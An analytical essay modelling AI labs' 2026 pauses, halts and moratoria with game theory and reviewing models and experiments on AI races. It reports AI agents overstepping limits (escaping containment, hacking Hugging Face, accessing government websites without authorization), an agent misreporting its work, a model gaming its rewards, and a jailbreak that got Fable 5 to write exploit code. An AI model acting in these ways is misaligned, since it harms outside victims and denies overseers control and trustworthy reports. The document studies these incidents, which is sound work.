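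The connection between the two firms was information. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to worry about its own systems, and Anthropic says it prompted the investigation that found Anthropic's own incidents. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause, yet it paused some of its work once it knew about the accidents. This suggests that having laboratories report accidents quickly would be an easy way to encourage halts, since a rival can act on such a report without trusting the firm that sent it.

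Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the industry. The first means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, and Anthropic lists its pauses as examples. The second means preventing a race to the bottom, which Anthropic says requires verifiable coordination between governments and firms. The two roughly correspond to private harm and shared risk, of which a firm can reduce only the former alone.

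### How private harm changes the game

The payoffs in the first section's prisoner's dilemma were T = 0.80, R = 0, P = −0.45 and S = −1.16, where 1 is the value of what an operator can win from its rival. They include the harm from a shared disaster but no harm that falls on one operator alone. Let k be the private harm an operator expects from running its own system, calculated as the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage to that operator. Halting avoids this harm whatever the rival does, so we subtract k from T and P, the payoffs for running, and leave R and S unchanged.

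If the rival halts, halting is better when 0 > 0.80 − k, that is, when k > 0.80. If the rival runs, halting is better when −1.16 > −0.45 − k, that is, when k > 0.71. The table assumes that both operators face the same private harm.

| Private harm k | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.16 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.95 | −1.16 | prisoner's dilemma |
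| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.16 | chicken |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.35 | −1.16 | harmony |

When private harm is below 0.71, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and an operator with a private harm of 0.50 runs as it would with none. Between 0.71 and 0.80 the game is chicken, so each operator would halt if it expected the other to run, but would much rather the other halted. Above 0.80, halting is dominant, so each operator would halt whatever it expected the other to do.

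Between the two thresholds, the game depends on the shared risk. In general the thresholds differ by (p2 − 2p1)D, which is (0.05 − 0.04) × 9 = 0.09 here. The middle range is chicken because two systems are more than twice as dangerous as one. If p2 were 3 percent instead of 5, the thresholds would be 0.80 and 0.89, with an assurance game between them. Two operators facing a moderate private harm might therefore try to outlast each other, or might need only to trust each other.

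A threshold of 0.80 is hard to meet if an accident is unlikely. The loss from an accident would have to be four times what the operator could win from its rival if the chance of the accident were 20 percent, but only equal to it if the chance were 80 percent. A laboratory whose agents have just escaped through a known gap is closer to the 80 percent case until it repairs the gap, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after incidents and not before them.

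The threshold is also lower for a short stop, because a laboratory that stops for two weeks loses less to its rival than one that stops for good. If both the prize and the shared risks are a tenth as large over those two weeks, the thresholds fall to about 0.07 and 0.08. A repair made during the stop can still prevent accidents long afterwards, so a two-week stop can be worthwhile when a permanent one would not be. The laboratory should restart once the repair has reduced its private harm enough, even if the shared risk has not changed.

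### What a laboratory has to lose

Part of k is the risk to the laboratory's own network. Anthropic names the theft of its models, its own models hacking their way out, and the misuse of its own or other models to attack its systems. It began a company-wide security effort in April, before the summer's incidents, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A firm that loses control of its own computers may lose its research and its customers' data, and its rivals may not suffer the same loss.

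An accident also leads to investigations and possibly legal claims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Any of them might bring a claim or hesitate to buy from OpenAI. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to fit here too, because customers have reason to leave if an agent exceeds their instructions and then misreports what it did.

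A lab that doesn't pause may also lose employees. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people.

Monitoring and isolation can also reduce these losses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the two measures bring k below the threshold with that much added computing, a firm will prefer resuming with them to staying stopped. This may be why the pauses lasted weeks and ended with new safeguards.

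### Other explanations for the pauses

The stops fit this account fairly well. Both laboratories sorted their work by risk, paused the riskiest parts longest and restarted the rest as repairs allowed. OpenAI admitted that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so stopping had a downside. But other motives could produce much the same pattern.

One possible motive for halting is publicity. The technology site tbreak quotes Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called OpenAI's August announcement "safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards are enough without government checks. If a firm gains reputation by halting, we add the gain to R and S, its payoffs from halting. Subtracting the same amount from T and P, its payoffs from continuing, would affect its choice in the same way, so we cannot tell from the choice alone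 whether the firm halted to gain reputation or to avoid a loss from continuing.

The timing helps a little in judging whether the labs paused for publicity, since a stop earns publicity only if people hear about it. OpenAI cut off its models' tools straight after the break-in and announced its two-week training pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Anthropic had discarded three days of training in February, after a model learned to game its rewards, and had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, both before the summer's incidents. The September pause looks less clear. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, while it was in force, and ended it on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October. For three weeks, a rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still on. The company may have needed the time to write up its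 security work.

Laboratories may also halt because of regulators. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, and the September pause came days after its agents had accessed the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau without authorization. A penalty that falls only on the firm responsible is part of k. But new rules for the whole industry would burden a laboratory even if its rival had caused the accident, so halting alone would not remove that risk. A laboratory that plans to sell shares to the public also has mixed reasons to halt, because investors may punish it for an accident or reward it for looking careful.

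The Hugging Face episode is the hardest to reconcile with the private-harm explanation. OpenAI's staff knew of one escape before the hack, cleaned up after it and let the models keep running. They may have underestimated the danger, and they did not know about the second escape. Still, they shut the models down only when another company became the victim. By then OpenAI could expect questions from outside, which suggests that the prospect of public blame mattered more than the escape itself.

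### When the harm falls on outsiders

Hugging Face's losses enter OpenAI's k only to the extent that courts, customers or regulators make OpenAI bear them. Suppose an operator expects running to do 0.20 of damage to itself and 2.00 to outsiders. The total of 2.20 is much more than the 0.80 it gains by running alone. But if it pays for only 10 percent of the outsiders' damage, k is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Halting becomes dominant only if it pays for more than 30 percent. Strict liability could therefore substitute for an agreement between rivals, at least for accidents that a court can trace to one firm and that the firm can afford.

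Liability would do much less about the largest disasters. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so an accident that just bankrupts it adds as much to its k as one a thousand times worse. Some of a shared risk also remains if one operator halts alone. In the example, halting alone only reduces the risk of disaster from 5 percent to 2 percent. The operator gains 0.27 from that reduction but loses 0.98 by giving its rival the advantage.

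Private harm can also differ between rivals. If one operator has a k of 0.90 and the other has none, the first halts and the second runs. The first gets −1.16, which is better than the −1.35 it would get by running. The second gets 0.80, and the world is still exposed to its system. A laboratory with weak security might stop while a better-protected one keeps running an equally dangerous model.

The summer's private accidents were small enough to survive and visible enough to prompt repairs, but a firm gets no such warning if a system's first serious failure is a shared disaster. A repair for one kind of failure also may not prevent the other. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in September whether OpenAI would find the root cause or put a plaster on the problem and resume as fast as possible. A firm that cares only about private harm has reason to stop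 repairing once running the system is in its interest again. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### Test systems and products

Most of what the laboratories stopped was development or internal use. OpenAI says that even its summer pause "did not halt all research", and its services to customers continued. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September and followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI was therefore releasing new systems in the same month that it paused training.

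In the model, a product is harder to switch off than a test because the operator gets a larger benefit, b, from running it whatever the rival does. This benefit raises the same two payoffs that k lowers, so halting is dominant only when k exceeds 0.80 + b. For an unreleased model in a hacking test, b is little more than some research time. For a product that earns half as much as the operator could win from its rival, the threshold rises to 1.30. An operator could therefore have good reason to shut down an experiment but keep a product running at the same level of private harm.

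## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: how dependence changes the cost of halting

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its most capable public model three days after launching it. The US government had left it little choice, so the episode is almost no evidence of which game Anthropic thought it was in. But people were already using the model, which made this a halt in the strict sense, and it gives some idea of the losses that a halt causes and a pause does not.

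### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June with strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. The letter required US permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

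The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The software developer Willison (2026) could still use Fable at 9:01 p.m. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59, requests to either model returned an error directing users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An operator that controls its own service can evidently halt it within hours.

The government acted because somebody had found and reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* also describes a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced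 models.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

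If Anthropic is right, the dangers from the rival systems overlapped, because an attacker who lost Fable could turn to GPT-5.5. In the first section's illustration, such overlap makes halting alone unattractive and widens the range of assurance games. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim, and the government lifted the order only after the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

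On 26 June the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

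### What users lost

The government halted only one side's model. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 running, although it limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to AM.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while existing Fable sessions ended in an error. Anthropic advised developers who had built Fable into their software to move to other models. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told developers who used Fable through its service that it did not know whether access would return.

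The Next Web reports that developers who had been testing Fable for production work went back to GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models, which it calls a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Subscribers had expected to use Fable at no extra cost until 22 June. They lost that access, but most had had only three days to build anything on Fable, and a somewhat weaker substitute was already available.

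There is little evidence that they switched to rivals. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, a model from a Chinese laboratory, had been the third most popular model among Kilo's users on the OpenRouter marketplace since the news broke. Kilo was promoting M3 and does not give its earlier rank. On 12 July Willison wrote that OpenAI was gaining users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access". By then the service was back, and the uncertainty was at least partly about whether ordinary subscriptions would keep including it. These reports do not show how much work people failed to finish during the outage or how many customers never returned, and we would need both figures to measure the losses from the halt.

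The halt also caused losses outside the country that ordered it. AM.ee reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the stoppage had affected customers in the United Kingdom as well as the United States, and brought up technological sovereignty. A government that orders a halt may ignore losses abroad, so the losses it considers may be smaller than those the system's users bear.

### Why a halt costs more than a pause

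A pause in development gives up only future gains, whereas a halt takes away a service that people already use. The order of 12 June covered access to two finished models, not the development of their successors. Most of the laboratory pauses later that summer applied to development and left products on sale.

A pause can even benefit customers at first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The laboratory can pause by stopping all research and using all its computing power for customers. This makes the service about 49 percent more valuable at first, because its monthly value is assumed to rise with the square root of the computing power behind it. Customers lose later because the models stop improving. A full halt would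 immediately reduce the service's value to zero.

We can add this loss to the first section's assurance game, in which T = −0.5, R = 0, P = −1.8 and S = −2.2. Let the *dependence cost*, H, be what an operator and its users lose when the operator switches off a system they rely on. It includes unfinished work, the expense of rebuilding software around another system, and income that the operator loses but its rival does not gain. Customers who move to the rival are already counted in V, the prize that one side wins from the other. An operator that halts loses H whatever its rival does, so we subtract H from R and S. This assumes that the operator counts its users' losses as its own. A government might, but a firm will count only part of them, just as it counts only part of the harm to outsiders.

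| Dependence cost H | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.20 | assurance game | 44% |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −1.80 | −2.45 | assurance game | 72% |
| 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −2.60 | assurance game | 89% |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −3.20 | prisoner's dilemma | no amount is enough |
| 2 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.80 | −4.20 | deadlock | no amount is enough |

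The game remains an assurance game while H is below 0.5, becomes a prisoner's dilemma between 0.5 and 1.8, and becomes deadlock above 1.8.

The dependence cost H makes trust harder to achieve long before it reaches 0.5. The critical belief in this example is (0.4 + H)/0.9. If two operators know nothing about each other's intentions, and each gives the other an even chance of halting, both will run instead of halting once H passes 0.05, a twentieth of the prize.

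H affects the choice in the same way as b, the previous section's benefit from running, but we need both because H can grow while the system's income and dangers stay the same. H grows as customers connect a new model to their software, retrain their staff and eventually stop maintaining their old way of working. Suppose H is zero at launch and rises by 0.1 a month. Two operators would be in an assurance game for the first five months, in a prisoner's dilemma until the eighteenth month and in deadlock after that. If they were instead considering a pause, their existing systems would keep running, so H would stay at zero and they would still be in an assurance game.

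A new system is therefore easier to halt than an old one, and it may be easier to repair. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which models how fast society should adopt a risky technology, similarly assumes that a technology's harms are harder to mitigate when it runs on a larger scale. Fable was three days old when it was suspended, so conditions for halting it were about as favourable as one could find. The same order a year later, with hospitals and banks relying on the model, might have met much more resistance.

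The case was also favourable because Anthropic halted alone. Fable's users could move to GPT-5.5, but if both firms had switched off their models, customers of each would have lost that alternative. Whether R exceeds T depends on the cost of a mutual halt. Suppose halting costs 0.1 when the rival keeps running and 0.6 when both stop. If T is −0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because R is −0.6. Someone who had estimated H from a one-sided halt would put R at −0.1 and expect an assurance game.

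### Danger that a pause leaves in place

A pause requires less sacrifice, but it may also reduce risk less. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes the risk of developing a technology from the risk of its continued existence. (Aschenbrenner also made the argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*.) The paper is about humanity's survival, and about economic growth in general more than AI, but the distinction applies equally to a single system.

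*Transition risk* comes from developing new technologies. We can think of each one as an experiment with some chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance does not depend on how many experiments take place at once, we can reduce the total risk only by giving some of them up, because doing them sooner or later does not change it.

*State risk* comes from existing technology and accumulates for as long as that technology remains in place. A 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over ten years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if progress stopped at a dangerous level of technology, the monthly chance would never fall to zero and catastrophe would eventually be certain. They conclude that faster progress usually lowers the total risk because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. This holds only if later technology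 is safer, and they admit that their simplest model gives no reason to think it will be, so they add a second model in which people choose how much consumption to give up for safety.

In the abstract of the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they allow that faster growth raises transition risk if experiments become disproportionately more dangerous as more happen at once. Even then, they say, the least risky growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

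Gan attributes the distinction to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to AI laboratories. A pause removes the danger of taking the next step, but the danger from the current model continues. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also assume that both profits and disaster risk continue while firms pause.

None of this counts against halting, because people can restrict the use of existing technology as well as stop developing it further. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, consumption is A times x, where A is the level of technology and x, between 0 and 1, is how freely people use it. A pause holds A fixed, whereas a halt lowers x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the chance of catastrophe rises with both, and more than proportionally with x. If it rises with the square of x, for example, halving use halves consumption but cuts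 the danger by three-quarters. An operator might then do better to restrict a system to its safest uses than to switch it off completely, much as the government restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations before it cleared Fable for everyone.

Their first model can also be used to value a temporary halt. When people return to an older technology for a while, the monthly risk changes by the older technology's hazard minus the newer one's. Users who fell back on Opus 4.8 for 18 days still faced its dangers, so the suspension removed at most the extra danger from Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic, that extra danger was close to zero, at least for the reported jailbreak. A good fallback makes a halt less disruptive, but the halt is also less useful if the fallback is nearly as dangerous.

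Suppose two rivals are in an assurance game about building their next systems, and the systems they already run carry the danger in our example, a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 9. If they agree to pause building, they avoid the danger from the new systems, but each still expects to lose 1.8 from the existing ones. If they halt the existing systems instead, each loses H. Both are better off halting than running their systems if H is below 1.8, but the halt is self-enforcing only if H is below 0.5. Between these values, the rivals can sustain a pause through trust alone, but the danger from the existing systems remains. They could remove it with a halt only if somebody enforced the halt.

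### Dependence can also make disaster worse

So far H has made halting less attractive, but dependence may raise the cost of disaster as well as the cost of halting, because users who rely on a system have more to lose if it fails. A bank that has handed its payments to an AI model would suffer from a planned shutdown, but probably far more if the model corrupted its accounts.

Let d be the extra damage that a disaster does to an operator whose users still rely on its system. An operator that has halted has already lost its service, so d lowers only T and P, the payoffs for running. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if one side runs and 20 percent if both do, so we subtract 0.15d from T and 0.20d from P. With H fixed at 1, the results are as follows.

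| Extra disaster damage d | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −3.20 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | −1.25 | −1.00 | −2.80 | −3.20 | assurance game |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −3.80 | −3.20 | harmony |

If d is above about 3.3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again, with a critical belief of 62 percent when d is 5. If d is above 7, each operator should halt whatever the other does. Dependence can therefore make a halt harder or easier, according to how the damage from an uncontrolled failure compares with the loss from a planned shutdown.

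However, at a 15 percent risk, d has to be about 6.7 times H before the two effects on T and R cancel out, because an operator that halts is certain to incur H, while the extra damage occurs only if there is a disaster. A long failure might well meet this condition. If users lose the same amount for every month without the service, and the halt averts the whole 15 percent risk, d exceeds 6.7 times H when a disaster would interrupt the service for more than 6.7 times as long as the halt. A two-week halt for repairs would meet the condition if a disaster would cause an outage of just over three months. An indefinite halt would be unlikely to meet it unless the disaster destroyed much more than the service itself.

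Trammell and Aschenbrenner give another reason resistance to halting might weaken over time. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. If AI makes a whole country rich, its government may be more willing to bear a given H than it was at the start. The argument is less convincing for a firm that earns most of its income from the system it would have to switch off.

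An operator can also limit its dependence by keeping an older, safer model ready, as Anthropic could with Opus 4.8. A fallback lowers both the harm from a sudden failure (d) and the cost of a planned halt (H). At a 15 percent risk, it makes a mutual halt easier to sustain unless the reduction in d is more than 6.7 times the reduction in H.

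## Leaders and laggards: the Leuven model of a moratorium

An operator's decision to stop may depend on whether it is ahead of its rival or behind. Anthropic wrote this idea into its policy in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it now promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

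Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a high bar for "highly capable". The bar is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

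The policy as a whole reads more like that of a player in an assurance game, although this part sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match them and delay its own work until it can do the same. Since April the policy has also included a looser statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This covers the pauses of summer 2026, which Anthropic justified by citing accidents rather than a lead over competitors.

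A formal model from the University of Leuven predicts that a lead makes the leader more willing to stop and the other side less willing. The first effect seems natural, since the leader has time to spare.

### Four quantities and four thresholds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what they do:

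- The *capability gap* (Δ) is the leader's advantage, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- The *winner's advantage* (W) is how much better it is to win than to lose when nothing goes wrong. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W.
- The *cost of uncontrolled AI* (C) is how bad it is to lose control of the system, measured in units of a safe win. Both states suffer it, whoever built the system.
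- *Technological uncertainty* (σ) is how loosely the result of the race depends on the gap.

A state that pauses and still wins is certain to have a safe system, while one that races and wins has a safe system with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. They base the remaining 15 percent on their reading of expert surveys, in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10 percent chance.

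If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state prefers to pause against a pausing rival if

C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it prefers to pause against a racing rival if

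C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Applying both formulas to both states gives the model's four thresholds. Two intermediate lines in the published derivation contain slips, but the final formulas follow from the payoffs. The leader and the laggard differ only in L. The more likely a state is to lose, the more it gains from extra speed, and the worse a disaster has to be before it will pause.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. In *safe harmony*, both states pause. In *trust*, they play an assurance game. In *preemption*, both race. The fourth world, *subversion*, can occur only between unequal rivals. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

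The label "technological uncertainty" is a little misleading. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck matters. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, which is why the thresholds fall. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. But the model does not cover a government that doubts whether anyone can build superintelligence.

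### One example at three levels of danger

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ and the gap are both 0.2. The leader then has a 73 percent chance of winning if it and the laggard make the same choice. That rises to 85 percent if the leader races alone and falls to 56 percent if it pauses alone.

If its rival pauses, the leader will pause too when C is above −0.05. If its rival races, the leader will pause only when C is above 0.70. The laggard's thresholds are 1.57 and 3.63. The leader's first threshold is negative because racing alone would increase its chance of winning but slightly reduce its chance of winning *safely*, from 73.1 to 72.4 percent. The leader therefore has no reason to race against a laggard that has paused, even if losing control is no worse than losing the race.

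The next table gives each state's four payoffs, with racing in place of running and pausing in place of halting.

| Cost C | State | T | R | P | S | Its own payoffs form | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | leader | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 | assurance game | races |
| 0.5 | laggard | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 | prisoner's dilemma | races |
| 1 | leader | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 | harmony | pauses |
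| 1 | laggard | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.02 | prisoner's dilemma | races |
| 2 | leader | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.43 | harmony | pauses |
| 2 | laggard | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.07 | −0.11 | assurance game | pauses |

The leader and the laggard are never in the same game here, so whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma has no single answer when one side is ahead. At a cost of 0.5, the leader would keep an agreement to pause, but it knows the laggard would break it, so both race. At a cost of 1, the leader pauses regardless, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. At a cost of 2, the laggard would still race if the leader did, but it knows the leader will pause, so it pauses too.

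We can check Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge against the middle case. When the leader pauses alone, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 27 to 44 percent, so the less careful developer does gain ground. But the chance of a disaster falls from 15 to about 7 percent, because the state more likely to win has now paused. If we vary only the laggard's carelessness, pausing alone makes the world less safe only if a racing laggard would lose control more than 65 percent of the time.

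The result changes if the leader is much more careful than its rival. If the leader would lose control only 2 percent of the time while racing at the same speed, its pause makes the world less safe once the laggard would lose control more than 9 percent of the time. So the argument against pausing is sound for a firm whose safeguards are several times better than its competitors' but weak if they are only somewhat better, and every firm has an interest in believing that its own are several times better.

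### What a lead does to the chance of a mutual pause

The following table keeps the other numbers and changes the gap.

| Gap | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C > 0.76 | C > 2.16 | C > 0.76 | C > 2.16 |
| 0.2 | always | C > 0.70 | C > 1.57 | C > 3.63 |
| 0.4 | always | always | C > 2.10 | C > 4.58 |

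As the gap between two states widens, the leader becomes more willing to stop and the laggard less willing. At a cost of 1, evenly matched states could keep a mutual pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard would race.

A lead can also help by replacing trust. At a cost of 2, evenly matched states still need to trust each other. With a gap of 0.2 they don't, because the leader pauses whatever it expects the laggard to do, and the laggard then follows. This works only while the gap is moderate, and at 0.4 the laggard races again.

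Roussel and colleagues say that preemption dominates when the states are level, citing *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024). In this example, that is true only of the leader's behaviour, or of states that do not trust each other. If the states trust each other, the race is easiest to stop when they are level. This result could not appear in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues because, according to Roussel and colleagues, that model did not allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning and had no outcome corresponding to trust.

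A leader that wants its rival to pause could offer it a share of the benefits. If the loser of a safe race received 30 percent of what the winner gets, W would fall to 0.7 and the laggard's first threshold would fall from 1.57 to 0.80. Both would then pause at a cost of 1. The offer would be in the leader's own interest, because its payoff from a mutual pause would outweigh the extra risk of the laggard overtaking it. But the laggard would have to believe that the leader would pay after winning, when it no longer needed anything from the laggard.

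### Information and the number of competitors

According to Roussel and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing too much about a rival's progress increases the danger because it makes competitors skimp on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect the same in their own model but leave the question for future work.

Under the Leuven model's payoffs, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when neither state knows which one leads. Suppose that one state leads by 0.2 and each gives itself an even chance of being the leader. A mutual pause is then an equilibrium if C exceeds 0.50, whereas C must exceed 1.57 if both know who leads. When C is 1, each uncertain state needs to be only 25 percent confident that the other will pause for pausing to be its better choice. This is because each may be the leader, and the leader would gain nothing by racing alone.

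Inspectors who confirm that a state has paused provide the trust that states need to cooperate in an assurance game. But if they also reveal how far each state had got, the laggard may learn that it has little to lose by racing. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. The company must find out how far behind its competitors are before its promise applies, and publicly announcing that it was pausing because of its lead would show those competitors that they are behind.

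Roussel and colleagues, again drawing on Armstrong and colleagues, also expect more players to make a moratorium harder. If we extend their contest to several evenly matched states, all of which must pause, the threshold rises from 0.76 with two states to 1.35 with three and 1.81 with five. A state in a larger field is more likely to lose if everyone pauses, so it gains more from speed.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, list the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) among recent models of how uncertainty, information and competition can encourage risky deployment or too little spending on safety. They note that direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce, and they ran their experiment to try to provide some.

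### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the rounds paid.

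After the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a group that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

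The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to their rival. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player who had chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The effect appeared in every version of the analysis that tested for it.

The evidence for the claim in the title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This was the only one of four versions of the analysis in which the effect of position was statistically significant. In the two simpler versions, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. It would be unwise to treat the experiment as confirmation that laggards race, because the result is fragile and was found after the planned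 tests had failed.

The experiment also differs from the Leuven model in two important ways. A setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control in the Leuven model ruins both states. A player who was behind could therefore gamble without endangering anyone else. Players also could not pause, because even choosing Safe moved them forward.

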